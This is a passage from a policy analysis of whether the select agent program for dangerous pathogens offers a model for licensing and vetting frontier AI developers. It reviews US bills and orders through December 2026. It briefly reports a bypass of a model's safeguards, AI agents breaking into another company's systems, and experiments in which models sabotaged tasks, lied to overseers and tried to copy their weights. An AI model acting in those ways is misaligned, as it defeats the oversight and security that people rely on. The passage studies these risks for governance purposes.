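Anderson-Samways and Acharya judged the program favorably. All three officials considered registration effective. One said some applicants never get approved, and another said every maximum-containment laboratory she knew to have serious problems had been shut down. The third agreed but said one of her own researchers faced a year's wait. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also gave weight to the program's suspended and revoked registrations. They concluded that the government can license research as well as products, and that federal inspectors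 can oversee a highly technical field if they get continuing training and outside advice.

This is weak evidence for a new licensing system. Ten suspensions and revocations in 14 years among about 300 laboratories is roughly one per 420 laboratories each year, a rate that could reflect good behavior or weak enforcement. The three officials were judging a program they had helped to run. Two of them also had the impression that nobody had regulated transfers of these pathogens before the program, although Congress had ordered controls on transfers in 1996. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledged part of the problem, writing that some of their lessons came from general theory or from ideas that AI experts already favored, not from evidence about the program.

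They criticized the program for gaps in its list of agents and for reacting to terrorist incidents instead of anticipating new threats. They inferred that equally strict rules for AI development might come only after a serious accident or attack.

Their recommendations for AI go beyond copying the program:

- The government should license development, but only of the riskiest models, so that ordinary research stays free and the leading companies do not gain more market power.
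- Regulators should combine standard tests with case-by-case judgment. They should keep the tests secret or change them often, because a developer could train a model on published questions until it merely looks safe.
- If nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, the government may have to slow or pause development, or pay for more safety research, until prediction improves.

The last point draws on a 2010 National Research Council report, which considered whether regulators could recognize a dangerous pathogen from its genome alone. The council concluded that predictions reliable enough for regulation were many decades away. It suggested instead a database that would put a "yellow flag" on genetic sequences of concern. Anderson-Samways and Acharya proposed something similar for AI. Evaluators would study models that turned out to be dangerous, look for features that had preceded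 the danger, such as unusual size or training data, and demand more caution from anyone building a model with the same features.

The study says little about the FBI. It lists the bureau as involved "to a lesser extent" and calls its work "basically a thorough background check". "Thorough" is generous, because the check is a search of records and probably cleared Bruce Ivins. The study's lessons for AI address how the government might license a developer, but none concerns vetting the developer's staff or who should do it.

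### Whether existing law could reach AI models

If the select agent statute already covered AI models, the government would not need a new law. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) considered that possibility in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI. They ranked the select agent program last of 15 legal authorities by likely usefulness.

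The argument for using the statute starts with section 262a(b), which requires HHS to establish "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. The legal scholar Braden Leach argued in 2023 that this wording is broad enough to let HHS require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The same reasoning could extend to AI. If a terrorist can learn from a model how to make a listed pathogen, licensing the model is arguably a measure to prevent access to the pathogen.

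Bullock and colleagues thought this was unlikely, for several reasons. The provision's heading refers to transfers of listed agents, and HHS has used it only to regulate those transfers. HHS appears to read its authority much too narrowly to regulate AI. It also lacks the staff and expertise to regulate frontier models in general, though it might manage specialized models for drug discovery or gene editing. And if HHS tried to create a licensing system on this basis alone, courts would probably strike it down as *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress had granted.

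Even a successful attempt would leave a large gap, because the provision concerns access to listed pathogens and toxins and could hardly support rules for a model whose main danger is cyberattacks.

Bullock and colleagues were also doubtful about the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act, which prohibits knowingly helping others to develop biological weapons. The government could ask a court to block a model's release, arguing that the release would amount to such help. But there is no precedent for such a suit, and a court might not accept that the developer of a general-purpose tool had "knowingly" helped anyone.

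They had more confidence in export controls, which they rated as likely to be used further. In June 2026 the government used them against a frontier developer. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic in writing on June 12 that it needed a license to transfer its Mythos and Fable models abroad or to foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards that could expose their hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. On June 26 the department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely.

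The June letter controlled access to a model by nationality. The select agent program also restricts access by nationality, but it bars nationals of only a few countries, and the FBI checks other foreigners individually. Mills describes the letter as covering foreign nationals as a group, with no individual check that could clear them.

### Later designs

Since 2025, proposals have become more specific about institutions. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organization RAND, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. They then outlined three for AI developers, mainly to protect models from theft and tampering.

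In the strictest version, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. Participation would be mandatory for developers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer would register its model and assess it, receive a risk tier, and submit a security plan for the institute to review, approve and inspect. It would then file quarterly risk reports, and government specialists would try to break into its systems. A company that failed to meet these requirements could face a corrective action plan, escalating penalties or a suspension of operations. Apart from the attempted break-ins, this closely resembles how the CDC and APHIS regulate laboratories.

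The second version would cover only companies that want to sell AI to the federal government. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, would authorize them after an outside assessor checked their security. In the third, an industry consortium would set the standards and certify its own members after outside audits. Mitch and colleagues expected the mandatory system to achieve the most security at the highest cost to industry, and the other two to have weaker standards so that companies would join.

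The outlines of the three systems do not name anyone to vet a developer's staff. Personnel vetting appears only in a fourth option, voluntary cooperation, under which the government would give AI developers more access to its existing vetting programs. Companies could decline this vetting, whereas the law requires it for access to select agents.

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the developer as an entity, instead of attaching rules to each model that passes a computing threshold or to each use of AI. A company's overall spending on AI research could determine whether the rules apply to it. The advantage is that oversight would cover the company's security, internal use of models and research, however it trains any particular model. The select agent program also registers entities, but only for named agents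 and activities. The paper is mainly about which companies to regulate, and it leaves largely open which agencies would do the licensing, inspecting and vetting.

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, called for mandatory vetting of frontier models. Someone independent would have to determine whether a model is safe before its release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Defenders of critical infrastructure could get early access, and orders blocking a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

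Sexton suggested two possible evaluators. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that already tests models that developers volunteer. The other is private auditors, called independent verification organizations, that the government would license. Either would consult intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security about classified threats.

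The memo's main evidence is the Anthropic episode. Sexton argued that the order followed another company's call to officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations, not a systematic finding that Fable was more dangerous than its rivals. The administration later lifted the controls without explaining what had changed. The episode is a good argument for written criteria, but it is weaker evidence that a review before release would have caught the problem, because evaluators had already examined the model and outsiders still found a way around its safeguards.

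The anonymous proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would treat AI "the way America already treats" nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Science, energy, defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, and federal examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal borrows the CDC's scale of biosafety levels, which describes how to contain a germ, but not the select agent program's registration of laboratories or the FBI's checks.

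| Proposal | Who licenses or approves | Who inspects or tests | Who vets staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | An unspecified government body | An unspecified government body, with outside experts | Not assigned |
| Mitch and colleagues, mandatory system | New institute in the Commerce Department | The institute and government penetration testers | Not assigned |
| Mitch and colleagues, federal purchasing | General Services Administration | Outside assessors | Not assigned |
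| Mitch and colleagues, industry certification | Industry consortium | Outside auditors | Not assigned |
| Sexton, government option | CAISI | CAISI | Not assigned |
| Sexton, private option | Private auditors licensed by the government | The same auditors | Not assigned |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Nobody; agencies set hazard levels | Federal examiners inside the companies | Not assigned |

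As the last column shows, these proposals adopt the health agencies' part of the select agent program but mostly leave out the FBI's vetting. They focus on dangerous models and, in RAND's case, outside attackers, although an employee with access to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could copy the whole model.

### The main objections

#### Large companies could benefit

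Licensing can protect established companies because they can afford lawyers and security staff that a new competitor may not be able to. This concern is stronger when employees of the leading companies help write the proposal, as they did in 2023. Mitch and colleagues found some support for it in defense contracting, where many firms with fewer than 50 employees describe security rules as a serious barrier to entry.

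Supporters reply that a high threshold would exempt almost all developers, and that the government could subsidize compliance for smaller companies. But a growing company about to train its first frontier model would lose these protections and face the full cost of compliance just as it begins to compete with the leading developers.

Anthrax and Ebola research did not become concentrated in a few institutions when federal funding surged after 2001, but several public health and veterinary laboratories gave up Tier 1 agents or left the program.

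#### A license to publish may violate the Constitution

Nobody has a constitutional right to possess anthrax, but computer code can count as speech, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require the government's permission to publish. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the government's licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but said that courts should also consider what the code does, and that national security could justify some regulation.

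Supporters of licensing can build on that second point by arguing that model weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their message, and that a rule against a dangerous function does not target an opinion. Requiring developers to guard their weights against theft does not restrict publication, so RAND's security standards should be fairly safe from legal challenge. A power to forbid a release is much more open to challenge, especially when a developer wants to publish the weights openly. Clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a court would make that power easier to defend, because judges distrust licensing systems that let officials refuse or delay as they like.

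The courts have not settled how these precedents apply to AI models, so a licensing law would probably be challenged soon after it passed. A law would still be easier to defend than a rule an agency issued on its own, because the agency would also have to show that Congress had given it the power.

#### The government lacks experts

Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator that knows less than the companies may end up serving their interests. Anderson-Samways and Acharya thought the select agent program had found competent inspectors, but doubted that an AI regulator could do the same, because private AI salaries are so much higher. Sexton reported that CAISI's budget is $15 million a year and argued that it needs at least $100 million.

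Private auditors are one answer, because they can pay market salaries. But the developers would pay the auditors, who might then hesitate to fail a customer. Mitch and colleagues point out that the frontier AI industry consists of relatively few firms. The select agent program had 62 inspector positions in 2017 for well over 200 registered entities. An AI regulator would probably need fewer inspectors, though they would be harder to hire.

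#### Officials could abuse the power

A government that can block a model for safety reasons can also block it to punish a company. Sexton feared this and suggested that private auditors might insulate decisions from the White House. But he conceded that the leading bill for such auditors, the FRONTIER Act, would not do that. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, who would decide whether to suspend the model. The bill would not require anyone to approve a model before its release.

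The select agent program limits the same danger through published criteria, appeals and court review. An AI licensing program could easily copy those protections, but they would move more slowly than AI companies, which release new models every few months.

### Where US law stands in December 2026

No federal statute yet requires an AI developer to obtain a license or pass a review before it releases a model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process. According to Mills, the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to define which models count as "covered". It also stated that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, which in effect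 required a license for two models.

In July, after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

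On September 18 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would reverse the select agent arrangement, in which the FBI vets people and leaves the technical judgment to others.

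Senators were meanwhile negotiating a broader bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) linked to a larger federal role in testing.

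Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which came out at the start of December, is the proposal closest to a select agent license. It would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a revised FRONTIER Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Unlike the Senate draft of September, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

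Hashim and colleagues said that Schiff's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, the administration has gone well beyond the voluntary process in the June order. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure over licensing. Their laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, in force since January, applies to large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report safety incidents and publish how they manage risk, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

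The federal bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

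## How the division would apply to a frontier AI developer

Suppose a company of 5,000 people has trained a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Under a copy of the select agent program, a civilian agency would license and inspect the company, the FBI would search its employees' records, and the agency would decide who could work with the model. Bodies that could fill most of these roles already exist, but none yet has the standing powers over an AI developer that the CDC, APHIS and the FBI have over a laboratory with anthrax.

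The CDC's most likely counterpart is the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

| Function | Select agent program | Closest body for AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what is regulated | HHS and USDA, in a public list | Director of the NSA | Classified threshold for hacking ability only |
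| License the institution | CDC or APHIS | Commerce Department | No license needed; bills pending |
| Inspect it | CDC and APHIS | CAISSI | Tests models that developers volunteer |
| Search staff records | FBI | FBI, or the agencies that run security clearances | Government offers help with vetting |
| Judge reliability | Employer, for Tier 1 agents | Developer | At the company's discretion, within state law |
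| Decide on a person's access | CDC or APHIS | Commerce Department | Company decides, unless export rules require a license |
| Hear appeals | Secretary of HHS or Agriculture, then the courts | No obvious body | No appeal process for staff access |

### What would trigger registration

The closest AI equivalent to the select agent list is the category of "covered frontier model" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to qualify. The tests for this measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the category.

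A scientist can look up anthrax on the public list, but the AI tests are classified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but hiding the threshold for coverage is harder to justify. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but outsiders cannot check that the government treats companies alike.

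Timing is a bigger problem, because a developer may discover halfway through training that its model can help with a weapon, whereas a laboratory knows what it has ordered. If only hazardous models needed a license, the developer would be breaking the law as soon as the ability appeared. The select agent rules cover a similar situation. A laboratory that unexpectedly finds anthrax in a hospital sample is exempt if it promptly reports the bacterium and destroys or transfers it. A developer would be much less willing to destroy a model that had taken months to train.

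The obvious solution is to register the company before it starts training. The FRONTIER Act would move toward this by varying its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Size is easy to check, but a rule based on it would miss a small company that builds a hazardous model cheaply.

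Registration would also have to be faster than it is for laboratories, because developers release new models every few months. One laboratory lost a grant after waiting more than a year for approval of a change. Regulators would probably need to license a whole training program in advance, and require the company to stop and report if a test result crossed a set threshold.

### Who would inspect, and what they would look for

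CAISSI knows how to test models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and every major American frontier developer had agreed to give it access before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But these agreements are voluntary, and testing what a model can do doesn't show whether someone could steal it.

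Theft is a serious concern. In December, Mehta (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic below Level 3 of a RAND framework. Both companies reportedly lacked enough protection against sophisticated hackers working for governments.

The center is poorly equipped to take on inspections. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director, hired in April, lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The story reports a budget of $10 million a year, lower than the $15 million Sexton gave in August and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report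 to it informally. Critics fear this will politicize the center's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

CAISSI would at least avoid the CDC's problem of inspecting its own laboratories, because it does not build frontier models. The government as a whole is less independent of the developers. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An inspector who suspended a developer's license might cut off the military's access to a system it relied on.

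Inspectors would also have to change what they look for. Select agent inspectors spend long hours counting vials, but someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. It would make more sense to check who can read the weights, how much data can leave the network, and whether anyone reviews the logs. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file.

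The difference also affects enforcement. A regulator can make a company switch off its own model, as the Commerce Department in effect did in June, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

### Which employees would need vetting

Under the select agent rules, a technician who can open the freezer has access even if she never opens it. At an AI developer, the same test would cover engineers who can reach the stored weights and people who administer the servers, including employees of an outside cloud company. It could leave out a researcher who only types questions into an unreleased model. But internal models are typically more capable than the public versions and have fewer restrictions, so she might obtain weapons advice without access to the weights.

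Just Security proposes matching the depth of the check to the harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

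This resembles the Tier 1 system, but it would be harder to apply in an AI company if staff moved between projects as models changed. A laboratory can keep anthrax in a separate room, but a developer would need equally firm software barriers to keep the most heavily vetted group small.

### Which criteria would apply

The legal bars that BRAG enforces would be a poor fit for AI developers. For example, the FBI restricts anyone who has used marijuana in the past year, but such use is weak evidence that a person would steal a model. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law allows it.

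The CDC must refuse someone with a decades-old felony conviction, but it doesn't have to refuse someone suspected of working for a foreign power. An AI law would have good reason to reverse those priorities, because espionage is probably the main insider threat to a developer.

Nationality is the hardest criterion. The select agent bar on citizens of state sponsors of terrorism does not cover China, so a Chinese citizen with a valid visa and a clean record can pass the check. Extending the bar to every rival state would exclude a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In another count, 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS in 2024, earned their first degree in China. Neither figure measures citizenship,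 and many of these people may now be US citizens or permanent residents.

Just Security, citing The Information, reports that some officials had suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but that industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

Export rules offer a more selective method. When a company in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country. Companies in other industries have followed that rule for decades by limiting who can see what and applying for individual licenses where necessary. One set of arms export rules gives more weight to a person's conduct than to their nationality. It allows some transfers if the employer checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

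Even this approach has a hard limit, because the government's policy is to refuse licenses that would give Chinese citizens technical data about weapons, and a developer can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain such data. Just Security suggests keeping employees who are Chinese citizens out of work that deliberately draws out weapons information, such as some biological tests, while letting them use models for other work.

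### Who would decide, and who would hear appeals

In the select agent program, the FBI vets people and a civilian agency decides whether to approve them. The government has offered to help AI developers with vetting, but has left the decision to the company. A presidential memorandum of June 6, 2026 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing developers, and listed help with "personnel vetting" among the services they could offer. RAND had suggested something similar the year before.

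State law makes this help more valuable. If a California employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background, it must disclose the inquiry, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. If the government did the check, it could keep the intelligence to itself and send the company only a recommendation.

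BRAG already works much like this, except that it sends its results to the CDC or APHIS instead of the employer. That intermediate step would matter for AI because a developer might find it hard to ignore a recommendation from an agency that also buys its products, while a civilian regulator with legal power to disagree could ask for better evidence. Commerce may also get closer to the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as reported in May, includes a section on a counterintelligence office at the department.

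It isn't obvious who should hear appeals. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the company negotiated for two weeks until the department lifted the controls. An engineer who loses access to her work can't negotiate as a large company can. If the rules copied the select agent program, she could appeal in writing to the head of the department that refused her. Britain's separate appeal commission is a better model for politically sensitive decisions.

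### What vetting 5,000 people would involve

At BRAG's long-run refusal rate of 0.56 percent, vetting all 5,000 employees would produce about 28 refusals.

In late 2003 BRAG's new permanent staff could complete about 500 checks a month, so the company would wait ten months for the last of its 5,000 results. The temporary staff before them had completed 1,200 a month, which would shorten the wait to just over four months. Both rates show how slow vetting can be when an agency starts a program without enough people, but they don't predict how BRAG would perform now. At the old average cost of $181 a check, vetting all 5,000 people would cost about $905,000, which is little for a frontier developer. But they would add more than half to the 8,902 people who had select agent approval at the end of 2024, and several developers would need vetting at once.

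Limiting the check to people who could copy the weights or disable the safeguards would reduce all of these numbers. If there were 500 such people, BRAG would have needed one month to check them at its late-2003 pace and would have refused about three.

The refusal rate may not carry over to AI, partly because of marijuana use and the number of foreign staff. The choice of grounds for exclusion would probably matter most. Suppose a tenth of the 5,000 employees were Chinese citizens without permanent residence (an invented figure). Adding China to the nationality bar would exclude 500 people, about 18 times as many as the 28 refusals, even if the FBI suspected none of them.

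### Vetting customers

A developer can guard its weights well and still sell a hazardous capability to the wrong customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

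This arrangement resembles the rules for anthrax, under which anyone may receive spores that radiation has killed but only registered laboratories may receive live ones. Dugway's customers depended on a treatment that did not always work. Fable likewise depends on its safeguards working, and in June someone had already reported a way around those of an earlier version. Anthropic can change or withdraw its model after such a discovery, which Dugway could not do with spores it had already shipped.

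Mythos applicants are organizations, and an approved hospital or security firm could still employ someone dangerous. The first American pathogen controls, in 1996, also registered institutions without checking the people inside them, and Congress had added individual checks by 2002. A regulator could require customers to name the people who will use the model, as laboratories do, but checking all of them might take far more work than checking the developer's own staff.

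The company also judges applicants who want to pay it, so it has a reason to be lenient. It might also reject a competitor, and no AI licensing law gives a rejected applicant an appeal. Executive Order 14409 partly addresses this by letting developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners" for early access to covered models. A law could go further and require approval in advance, as the CDC and APHIS do for each transfer of a select agent.

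Customer vetting can also exclude too many people. In June, an order aimed at foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone.

### AI agents that act on their own

The FBI could run fingerprint checks on a developer's employees, but it could not vet AI agents this way. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems. No check on employees would have prevented that incident.

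In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue that government rules on insiders have the same gap. An insider is someone who misuses authorized access, deliberately or by mistake. An AI model on a classified network has extensive access that it could misuse, but most of the rules define an insider as a person. In experiments, models have sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and tried to copy their own weights. Pistillo and colleagues caution that behavior in artificial tests does not show what a model will do in ordinary use.

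They propose testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and blocking harmful actions as they occur. They also want written rules on which behavior should lead to a model losing its access. In a select agent system for AI, inspectors would handle nearly all of this. A law focused mainly on vetting staff would therefore miss a danger that has already caused a real break-in.

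### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Supporters of limiting a security agency to narrow, rule-bound vetting worry about how it might use a broader role. Under the select agent statute, the FBI cannot use its records search to demand changes to a laboratory's research or contracts. A similar limit would matter to an AI company in conflict with the national security establishment, such as Anthropic.

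Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Two of three appeals judges accepted this argument on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

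A military that depends on a model has reason to worry that the supplier might limit it at a critical moment, and searching employees' records would not settle that worry. A company also has reason to fear an agency that can label it a security risk during an argument over contract terms. Sexton asked whether the same quarrel had influenced the June export order, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received very different treatment. The administration has not explained its reasons, so this suspicion is hard to confirm or dismiss.

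The roles already overlap at the Pentagon, which is Anthropic's opponent in court. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The NSA is also reportedly an Anthropic customer. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Axios report from April that it was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklist.

Still, the select agent division would not have prevented this dispute. The Pentagon used its powers over suppliers, and it would keep them even if Congress gave the FBI a narrow vetting task, because the division limits only how an agency uses vetting. The dispute is therefore a good reason not to give a security agency open-ended authority to judge AI companies, but weak evidence that the select agent model would protect them.

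### Lost talent and missed insiders

Critics of vetting can argue that it would exclude useful people while letting dangerous ones through. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because of the wait for clearance, and AI developers depend on foreign researchers. Researchers turned away by AI developers would have other offers. Just Security points to Chinese programs that recruit top scientists, including some with no previous ties to China. A researcher who moved to a Chinese company would legally take valuable knowledge there, so an overcautious rule could cause some of the loss of knowledge it is meant to prevent.

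The FBI's check probably cleared Bruce Ivins, and a recruited spy would be at least as careful to keep a clean record. Missing a spy could also do more harm at an AI developer. Someone who steals a trace of anthrax still has to grow it and turn it into a weapon, while someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough computers to run the model.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and the case has drawn attention to insiders. Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources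 say* (2026).

Tighter access controls work against any insider, including one whom the FBI has cleared. If copying the weights required two people, a single spy could not do it. Vetting would still matter, because two spies could approve each other and someone trustworthy has to administer the controls. But a developer with limited time should probably first reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, and then vet those who remain.

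### Putting a security agency in charge

The United States has been moving toward a larger role for security officials. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the SI Force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The administration has kept its approach voluntary so far. When it announced an executive order and an industry accord in September, Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

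The case for a security agency is that it has information that others lack. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists access to classified intelligence among the federal government's unique advantages. An agency that tracks foreign spies can warn a developer about an actual plot without first passing secrets through a civilian regulator. It also already employs people who understand hacking.

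But it would probably publish less, as the hidden testing framework suggests, and outsiders could not easily tell a sound decision from a political one. Its knowledge of hacking also would not qualify it to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The CDC and APHIS have been flawed inspectors, but GAO could examine their work in public and get them to change it.

### Leaving vetting to employers

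OpenAI and Anthropic have already been building their own defenses against foreign state espionage by hiring from American intelligence agencies, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

An employer can talk to applicants, call their references and notice when someone starts copying unusual files. These methods might have raised questions about Ivins. Employers can also start at once, without a new law. But they cannot search the government's classified case files or learn that an applicant is under investigation, and California law complicates some of the checks they could buy. They also compete for scarce researchers, which gives them a reason to overlook doubts about a brilliant applicant.

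The Tier 1 rules pair the FBI's search with the employer's judgment. For AI, this seems better than employer vetting alone, provided that employees can challenge the decisions of both.

### Embedded outside evaluators

Developers have also started letting outsiders work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in the summer of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

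OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Evaluators of this kind could correct a weakness of the select agent program. Laboratories such as Dugway could prepare for inspectors' occasional visits, but a developer would find it harder to mislead someone who is in the building every week. METR and the others can also hire experts without being tied to government salaries.

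Outside evaluators such as METR are no substitute for a licensing agency, because they cannot suspend a company's work, and a company that agreed to let them in could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. The agreements also do not make them responsible for vetting staff. Evaluators add to the number of people with sensitive access, so if Congress created a select agent system for AI, the six METR staff at Anthropic would need the same FBI check as the employees they work beside.
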